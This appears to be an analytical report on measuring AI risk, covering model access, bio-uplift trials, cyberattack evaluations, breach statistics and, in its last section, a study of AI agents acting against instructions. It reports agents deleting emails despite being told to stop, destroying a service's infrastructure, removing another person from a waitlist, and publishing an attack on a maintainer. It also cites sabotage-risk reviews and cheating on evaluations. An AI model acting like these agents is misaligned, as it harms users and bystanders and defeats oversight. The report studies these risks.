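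If the same delays applied to Fable 5.2, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. This is a guess, because Fable 5.2 was unusually far ahead of the trend and a general index may not predict the delay for a particular dangerous skill. Still, a hazard that one company controls today may be beyond anyone's control within a year. Until then, defenders have time to reduce vulnerability, for instance by fixing software flaws or improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

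### One model, two releases

Anthropic's release of 9 November 2026 clearly illustrates the difference between hazard and exposure. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Fable is available on every paid plan and to software developers, while only vetted groups can use Mythos. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

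In the invented example above, 10 million users with the unguarded version would carry out two attacks a year, and safeguards that stop 95% of misuse would reduce that to 0.1. If 20,000 vetted people got the unguarded version, and were as likely as anyone else to have bad intentions, they would account for 0.004 attacks a year. Many of them are specialists with laboratories, so perhaps all of them have the skill and materials for an attack. That would raise their figure to 0.04, still below the 0.1 from the guarded version.

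The hazard is the same in every case because the model is the same. Access determines exposure, and safeguards lower the harm rate per attempt. A headline about the model's dangerous capabilities would be equally true of all these arrangements, even though the expected number of attacks differs by a factor of 500.

Safeguards also make test results harder to interpret. When an earlier model, Fable 5, detected a risky question, it could refuse or pass the question to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that some evaluators tried to measure the model's own ability, while others scored what a customer would get. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions in one of its tests. Scores based on what customers get therefore understate what the underlying model can do. Mythos 5, the same model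 without the safeguards, would have given a better measure of the hazard, but outside evaluators generally couldn't get access to it.

METR got early access to the next version and recorded its observations on 23 September, more than six weeks before the public release. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

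The same dates show that people at Anthropic could use the model well before the public could. Exposure inside a company involves few people, but they may give a model wide access to valuable systems. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who warn that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

### Biology: rising scores and an almost empty record

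Biological weapons are among the most feared uses of AI. Public records contain few if any cases in which help from AI led to a biological attack, but AI models have scored high on relevant tests for some time. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly and outscored 94% of the experts.

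Even if a model has more knowledge than an expert, it may not enable a novice to perform like one. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with only the internet scored 25% on average, and plans written with the internet and Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, each with a margin of error of 13 percentage points. The improvement was large enough that Anthropic could not rule out a need for stricter protections, so it released the model with them.

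*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similarly large effect across eight sets of problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't making full use of them.

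In a real laboratory, AI gave novices almost no advantage. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the summer of 2025, they attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

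So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could have made success nearly three times as likely. The results for single tasks suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

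Together, the studies suggest that in mid-2025 AI helped novices far more with written work than with practical work. Laboratory work depends on manual skill, equipment and noticing when something looks wrong. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo building in 1993 killed nobody.

The laboratory trial is also out of date. The best models available that summer scored about 150 or less on the ECI, compared with 174 for Fable 5.2. Newer models may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph, and novices may now be better at asking for help. Only another trial could show whether the advantage seen in written tests now extends to laboratory work.

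A new trial would be harder to design because, as AI becomes a normal part of research, a group working without it becomes a less realistic comparison. Bogaart and colleagues note that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers could instead compare a new model with an older one, as METR's pilot did. This would show how much the new model adds to the hazard, but not how much AI has added in total.

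### What an absence of catastrophes proves

Chatbots have been in wide public use for about four years without causing a catastrophe. Statisticians have a simple way to work out what such a record can rule out, called the rule of three. If catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is

P(no events) = e^(−λn)

The upper limit with 95% confidence is the rate at which an empty record would have only a 5% chance:

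e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

Four years without a catastrophe therefore put the upper limit on the rate at 0.75 a year, or three every four years. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't rule out any rate below that limit. Lowering the limit to one catastrophe a century would take 300 years without one.

The rule also assumes that the rate doesn't change, which is doubtful when models improve every few months. Suppose the rate doubles every year. If it was λ in the first year, the expected number of events over four years is λ + 2λ + 4λ + 8λ, or 15λ. The limit on this sum is still three, so λ could be as high as 0.2. Four years without a catastrophe would then be compatible with a rate of 1.6 in the fourth year and an expected 3.2 catastrophes in the fifth.

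The relevant record is even shorter for a new capability. A month without a catastrophe after a model's release offers little reassurance, because it is consistent with a rate of up to about 36 a year.

A record without catastrophes is still some evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of catastrophe is 2% a year, the probability of four years without one is 92%. If the chance is 20% a year, that probability is 41%. Someone who initially found both estimates equally plausible should now favour the lower one by a little more than two to one. The record is much stronger evidence against the view that catastrophe was nearly certain by now.

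Near misses are more informative than harmful incidents because they are more common. For example, failed attempts to obtain dangerous materials with a chatbot's help could show whether people were getting closer to carrying out an attack. But near misses would have to be recorded consistently, which raises the same problems that incident databases have.

### Limited capability, fast growth and slow diffusion

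People who accept the same test results can still disagree sharply about the risk. One example is Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk, the risk that its models act against human intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still support "very low".

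METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also thought the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* put less weight on safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Their reassurance therefore depends on the hazard being small, and it weakens as models become more capable. The report covered models up to mid-July, and Mythos 5.2 is substantially more capable than those models. A model that could carry out long, secret projects without mistakes would remove the main reason for METR's view. Better evidence about the models' intentions, or monitoring that reliably caught sabotage, would give a different reason to think the risk was low. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should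 be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that a company has trained its models to do well on them.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts more weight on how fast capability is growing. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that every author expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

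If AI speeds up AI research, better models help produce even better ones, and the hazard could outgrow safeguards designed for today's models. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

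The ECI has recently risen at about twice its old pace, as would be expected from such a speed-up, but two Anthropic releases five months apart are too few to establish a new trend. More computing power could also have caused the faster rise. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity companies add doubles every nine months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such forecasts rely on benchmarks that exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compared time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

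A constant gap of that size would delay the predicted capabilities without refuting the forecasts. If time horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America describes METR's original trend, then real work would lag the benchmarks by five doublings, or about 20 months. Naam's more serious point is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Another year of such slow growth would be strong evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but Naam's argument would fail if real work started to catch up with the benchmarks.

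Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to improve quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI has effects. A hospital that buys a better model still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks a computer can check and its results on open-ended tasks, which fits METR's findings about judgement.

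In terms of the risk equation, they expect exposure to grow more slowly than capability and want to use the extra time to reduce vulnerability. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. On this view, a record score on an index is only weak evidence that harm is about to rise.

The argument works better for some harms than for others. A bank may take years to put an AI system in charge of its loans because it has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators, but a criminal doesn't have to do either. For misuse, the argument depends on attackers facing delays of their own, such as the practical difficulties that stopped most novices in the laboratory trial. AI agents can also cause harm within a company that adopted them early, even if other companies adopt them slowly. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026)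 discusses several such cases at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The time between a capability's first appearance in tests and its first harmful use would help to settle this. If it stayed at several years for most dangerous capabilities, Kapoor and his co-authors would have a strong case that diffusion limits harm. If it shrank to weeks, test scores would deserve much more weight as a warning. A new laboratory trial with 2026 models would provide evidence sooner. If the models gave novices a large advantage, that would mean one of the main practical barriers to biological misuse was weakening.

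## Cyberattacks: capability, attempts and losses

Cyberattacks are a good place to look for signs that AI capability is leading to harm, because they happen every day, attackers need no laboratory, and criminals can adopt a new AI tool as soon as they get it. Researchers and officials have published evidence from 2026 on most parts of the risk equation, but only the capability evidence comes from controlled tests.

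### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and has models attack them without human help. Taking full control of one of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

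A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the newer one was better at attacking this network, because the results of two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed that attack.

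OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees cyberattack skills as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. A developer can therefore create this hazard without training a model to hack.

The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

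The December results come from a much harder network, Zero Energy. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI tested three OpenAI models on it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The times and costs in the table come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

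| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's headline are much shorter than the median and presumably come from a fast run. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but at 95% confidence its true success rate could be as low as 78%.

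AISI tested all three models on the same network, so the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two newer models is strong evidence that capability rose. A comparison between April and December is rougher because the networks were different.

### How realistic the December test was

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. One set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

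In other ways, the test could have been harder than attacking a real company, because the network had no real users who might make mistakes and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in most organisations. AISI also thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

The lack of active defenders in a test matters less for organisations whose own defenders miss intrusions. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which testers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, got deep into the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. For the other, a test without defenders may be a fair guide to how it would fare in a real attack.

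A second tester also found a large improvement, but with clearer limits than AISI did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite".

Test scores can be misleading in other ways. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that raising the limit on a model's computing power changes both its measured capability and the apparent pace of progress.

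Measured progress has nonetheless outpaced AISI's own estimates. Like METR, AISI tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, in this case cybersecurity tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year.

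### From capability to use

Falling costs can increase the number of attacks even if success rates don't change. Suppose a criminal has a 30% chance of stealing $1,000 from a small company, for an expected gain of $300. On average, the attack loses money if the AI costs $429 and makes money if it costs $168. At the lower price, many companies that were too small to be worth attacking become targets. A real calculation would include other expenses, such as hiding the money, and the AISI costs apply only to one simulated network.

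Most criminals can't use the models from the December test with the safeguards off, so open-weight models are a better guide to what they can use. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI had published tests of GPT-6 Astra by 28 September 2026. If open-weight models stayed no more than seven months behind, one would match GPT-6 Astra by the end of April 2027. However, AISI cautions against this extrapolation because its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

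### Was Claude Mythos Preview a leap?

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview's hacking skills so dangerous that it first gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and had been released without catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about finding software flaws and exploiting known ones.

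Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index of how well models exploit security flaws. Mythos Preview reached a level in April that the trend since early 2025 predicted for November, which put it roughly seven months ahead (90% confidence interval, three to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval, one to five months).

Epoch AI thinks the sceptics were partly comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which performed similarly. Several of their benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models, since both scored close to the maximum. Newer, harder benchmarks showed a large gap between them.

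The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so organisations were also searching much harder. The May figure is 3.6 times the baseline, so if organisations searched twice as much, the number of flaws found per unit of searching would have risen only 1.8-fold. If they searched 3.6 times as much, it wouldn't have risen at all.

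Participants' experiences differed. The security company Palo Alto Networks said the latest models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

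Mythos Preview may still have helped software maintainers spend more of their time on repairs. Epoch AI concludes that it gives fewer false alarms than earlier models and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

### Are there more attacks?

Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the trend in attacks three times in autumn 2026, and the descriptions seem to conflict. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing record numbers of fixes but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise"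 in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

All three statements could be true if attackers were switching to AI without attacking more often. Suppose there were 1,000 attacks a month in both summer and autumn, but the number using AI rose from 50 a month to 300. AI-assisted attacks would have risen sixfold with no change in the total. Alternatively, the total may have risen, and the NCSC may not have had enough evidence to say so until late November. The reports give no counts, so outsiders can't tell whether the total rose.

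The NCSC says AI has made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It attributes much of the drop in cost to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. But attackers are still exploiting familiar kinds of weakness, and the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. So the NCSC was not seeing in real attacks the kind of original research that AISI saw in its December test. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly forecasts that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks.

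Current AI attack tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, which affects the number of attacks recorded as well as the harm they do. If defenders notice 60% of AI-assisted attacks but only 20% of others, a complete switch to AI would triple the number they notice even if the number of attacks didn't change. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier, in which case detected attacks could fall even as the total rose.

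Japan has a count, but it covers breaches rather than attempts. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the news site Nippon.com, reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. The daily rate rose from fewer than seven to about 52, an increase of nearly eightfold or more.

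AI may have played a part in many of these breaches, but no published figure supports a more precise claim. If every report above the spring rate involved AI and none of the others did, about 87% of the reports would involve AI. The increase could also have other causes. A single break-in at a company that stores data for others can lead hundreds of its customers to file reports, and publicity about attacks can prompt companies to look for breaches they had missed. Sixteen days is too short a period to show whether the higher rate lasted.

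### Breaches at banks and insurers

The communications company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches. Mengesha and colleagues used it to study financial organisations, a frequent target, and found that the trend depends on the firms counted. In the table, the figures for smaller firms are the total minus the other two groups.

| Size of organisation | Breaches, Nov 2023–Oct 2024 | Breaches, Nov 2024–Oct 2025 | Change |
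|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 employees | 117 | 50 | −57% |
| Fewer than 1,000 employees | 162 | 358 | +121% |
| Unknown | 648 | 892 | +38% |
| All | 927 | 1,300 | +40% |

The figures don't reliably show that big banks became much safer (top row) or that finance came under growing attack (bottom row). Verizon doesn't know the size of about 70% of the organisations. If 67 of the 892 breaches at organisations of unknown size in the second year had been at large firms, and none of the 648 in the first, the fall at large firms would disappear.

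The sample also changes from year to year, because Verizon combines its own cases with data from a varying mix of police forces, insurers, security firms and other contributors. If one security firm that handled 70 breaches at large banks stopped contributing, the count would fall from 117 to 47 even if the actual number of breaches stayed the same. Mengesha and colleagues think noise and changes in the sample explain the fall better than a drop in attacks does.

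Confirmed breaches across all industries in the dataset also rose by at least 80%, from 12,195 to more than 22,000, so the 40% rise in finance could come partly from wider data collection. Finance's share of confirmed breaches fell from 7.6% to 5.9% or less.

### Why the trend has no classification

Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know what share of the large financial organisations that attackers target with AI suffer a data breach. To calculate this, they needed the total number of organisations attacked, including those where the attack failed. Nobody has that number, because failed attacks usually go unreported.

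Without it, the same rise in breaches is compatible with opposite trends in the harm rate. In this invented example, breaches rise by 40% in both cases:

| | Attacks | Breaches | Breaches per 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Year 2, if attacks doubled | 20,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Year 2, if attacks rose by a fifth | 12,000 | 140 | 11.7 |

If attempted cyberattacks doubled but successful ones rose by less, either defences improved or attackers became less careful. If attempts rose by only a fifth and successful attacks rose by more, a larger share of attempts was getting through. These two cases might call for quite different policies.

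Verizon distinguishes incidents from breaches, but the ratio between them isn't a reliable measure of how often attacks succeed. An incident is an event that compromises data or systems, and a breach is an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an outsider. At large financial firms, breaches made up 87% of incidents in the first year and 96% in the second. Mengesha and colleagues think these shares are high because large firms deal with unsuccessful attacks internally and call in outside investigators mainly after data has leaked, not because nearly every attack succeeds.

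An estimated 1,500 to 2,500 large financial organisations worldwide are possible targets, but this number is little help in working out how often attackers target each one.

The role of AI was equally hard to measure. The AI Incident Database had one matching entry for the first year and two for the second, while the OECD monitor had three and four. Verizon also published data from Anthropic on 793 people or groups who broke Anthropic's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median person or group asked for help with about 15 attack techniques. These data show how attackers used one company's models, but include only those Anthropic caught.

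Mengesha and colleagues ended up assuming that practically all sophisticated attacks on finance now involve some AI. This is plausible given how broadly they define AI use, but it leaves no comparison group of attacks made without AI, so even a perfect count of breaches would not show whether AI had made attacks more successful.

They suggest asking security experts, or using the reports that financial firms must make to government authorities. Anyone who collected such data would also have to decide what counts as one attack. An AI agent might try thousands of ways into a company in a night, where a person would have tried ten. If each try counted as an attack, the success rate would fall sharply even if the company was more likely to be breached. Counting each attacker's whole campaign against one company as a single attack would avoid this problem.

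### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to Binance's own investigation, the theft took months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool (Futurism, 2026).

The AI tool belonged to Binance, not the attackers. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI.

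If Segal is right, the theft suggests that AI tools can expose companies to attack, but it is poor evidence that more capable AI models are making hackers more dangerous. A company that gives an AI tool access to valuable systems also gives attackers something new to hijack, so it can become more vulnerable even if the attackers' skills stay the same. To track this, researchers would need to know how many companies use such tools and what the tools can access, which scores on hacking tests don't measure.

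The share of the $6.3 billion attributable to AI depends on what would have happened without the tool. AI may have added nothing to the loss if the thieves had another way in, but it contributed to all of it if the tool was essential. An analyst who labelled the theft "AI-related" would add the full amount to the year's AI losses in either case.

The theft does show how large a single loss can be. At $6.3 billion, it equals almost three-quarters of the $8.65 billion that nearly 73,000 people told the FBI they lost to investment fraud in 2025. Any estimate of the worst possible cyber theft now has to be at least that large.

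This one theft is not enough to establish that such thefts are becoming more common or that the average attack is doing more harm. When one event occurs in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate runs from one every 40 years to more than five a year. Because cyber losses are heavy-tailed, the theft will dominate any average for 2026 that includes it. Analysts could report the year's losses with and without it.

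### Whether defenders are keeping up

AI also helps people who defend software, because attackers can no longer use a flaw once maintainers have found and fixed it. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and Linux developers fixed more than 1,000 in the operating system's core in one month, according to NCSC chief executive Richard Horne, whom Martin quotes.

The number of flaws fixed is an uncertain guide to safety because nobody knows how many remain. Fixing 1,000 flaws greatly reduces vulnerability if there were 2,000 to begin with, but barely reduces it if there were 100,000. New code also adds new flaws. A better sign of progress would be if the same effort spent searching the same software turned up fewer serious flaws, as may have happened with curl.

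A fix also protects only the organisations that install it, and publishing it can help attackers work out what the flaw was. If attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw, a company that installs updates after 20 days is safe from it. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the company is exposed for 15 days, and for five days even if it halves its own delay. Epoch AI expects that wide access to models like Mythos Preview would require much faster fixes to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

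Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. He argues that automated defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on. A criminal loses little when an attack fails, while a defensive system that wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers can do serious harm. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders can still do much to prepare for automated defence. Researchers also measure defence far less than attack. Only one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index was explicitly about defence.

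Evidence from 2026 suggests that defenders gained first. From spring to early autumn, software makers found and fixed many more flaws, and officials saw no matching rise in attacks. Since September, the NCSC's "marked rise" and the jump in Japanese breach reports have pointed to gains for attackers.

The gains to defenders and attackers probably affected different organisations. The NCSC says good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, and that AI is leaving organisations that neglect the basics less room for error. A company that installs updates promptly may be safer than it was a year ago because its software has fewer flaws. One that doesn't may be in much more danger, because a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found by attackers in minutes.

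### Which factors rose

| Factor | Change in 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack capability of the best models | Rose | Newer models beat a network that an older one never did |
| Attacks that use AI | Rose by an unknown amount | The NCSC's observations, without a count |
| All attempted attacks | Unknown | Failed attacks go unreported |
| Success rate per attack | Unknown | No count of attempts |
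| Flaws found and fixed | Rose | Records from software makers |
| Flaws still open to attackers | Unknown | Nobody can count undiscovered flaws or missed updates |
| Average loss per attack | Unknown | One enormous theft is not a trend |

The increase in attacks that use AI is the least certain, because it is based on the judgement of one agency, the NCSC. The NCSC could make that judgement much more useful by publishing separate monthly counts of the attacks it investigates that did and didn't use AI.

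Researchers could also measure attempts directly by putting decoy computers with no legitimate users on the internet and recording every attempt to break in. This would capture failed attacks that companies never report. Decoys would miss carefully targeted operations such as the Binance theft, but they could show whether automated attacks were becoming more common.

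## AI agents that act against instructions

AI agents sometimes delete files, send messages or change settings without being asked, or after their users expressly forbade it. News-based databases miss most of these cases, so the Loss of Control Observatory looks for them in posts on X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs the observatory with funding from AISI. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes one of the observatory's cases, involving an Australian gym member who used an agent called OpenClaw. Apparently without the user's knowledge, the agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular class, which got the user a place.

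### 698 incidents in five months

The observatory's study, *Scheming in the wild*, covers 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Its researchers collected 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model kept the 183,420 posts that seemed to report an AI system deceiving people or acting against their wishes. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each of these from 0 to 9, mainly for how convincing the evidence was. The 895 posts that scored five or more described 698 separate incidents.

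In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, a coding agent destroyed the infrastructure behind a working service, including two and a half years of student submissions. The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Most of the losses were small or recoverable.

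The study defines "scheming" as covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer doesn't share, but the word is too strong for many of these cases. Some of the agents counted disobeyed openly, and the researchers acknowledge that the worst losses may have come from agents misunderstanding their instructions.

The study compares growth in incidents with growth in two kinds of talk on X:

| Count on X | 12 Oct–12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb–12 Mar 2026 | Growth |
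|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that seemed to report such behaviour | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts reacting negatively to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Incidents rose from 65 to 319. If people had only been talking more about misbehaving AI, incidents should have grown about as fast as the posts in the second row, to around 111. General annoyance with AI grew even more slowly than those posts, so it can't explain the rise either.

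Scoring mistakes are also unlikely to explain the rise. If Opus 4.6 had wrongly passed one post in every 1,000 throughout the study, about 31 of the first month's incidents and 53 of the last month's would be false, and the true count would have risen nearly eightfold, from 34 to 266. Mistakes could have created the trend only if the error rate had risen. The researchers checked the scoring on only 52 posts, where Opus 4.6 agreed with the human consensus (a kappa of 0.77) slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.70).

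But the comparison doesn't rule out growth in the number of agents in use. OpenClaw and several more capable coding models came out during those five months, and most people who report incidents are software developers, who tend to try such tools first. If these developers tripled their use of agents and became 1.7 times as likely to post about a given failure, those two changes alone would multiply the count by 5.1, and the harm rate per run would have fallen slightly.

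The researchers say they can't separate the effect of more use from that of a greater tendency to misbehave. To measure the tendency, they would need to know how many interactions went without a problem. People may also have become better at documenting failures. A post with a complete screenshot is more likely to score a five than a vague complaint about the same event, so better evidence would raise the number of recorded incidents even if the amount of discussion stayed the same.

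### A record in July?

The observatory later counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up 94% from an implied 158 in June, according to 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*. The increase is too large to be chance if people report incidents independently of each other.

July had 9.9 incidents a day, about the same as the last 32 days of the original study, which had 319 incidents, or 10.0 a day. July was therefore less exceptional than headlines about a record suggested. The increase from June looked steeper because June was well below the 2026 average. The observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents that year by late August, an average of at least 200 a month.

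Publicity may also have contributed. On 16 July the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems, and the coverage that followed could have led more people to post about their own agents. Daily counts for July would help test this. If the rise began in the first two weeks, the coverage can't have caused it.

The observatory also says that a growing proportion of incidents are severe. Eastern Eye reports that the observatory judges severity by the degree of deception or misalignment involved, and that most incidents did no significant harm. This measures how the agent behaved rather than how much damage it did, so an agent that lied elaborately about a trivial task could rate as more severe than one that deleted a company's database by mistake.

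The study's 0–9 scale also combines the quality of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour. A post might score a five because the agent did something minor or because the screenshot was incomplete. If the observatory still uses this scale, better screenshots would make incidents appear more severe. Only 30 of the study's 698 incidents (4%) scored at least seven. At that rate, there would have been about seven such incidents in June and 13 in July, too few to show a change from one month to the next.

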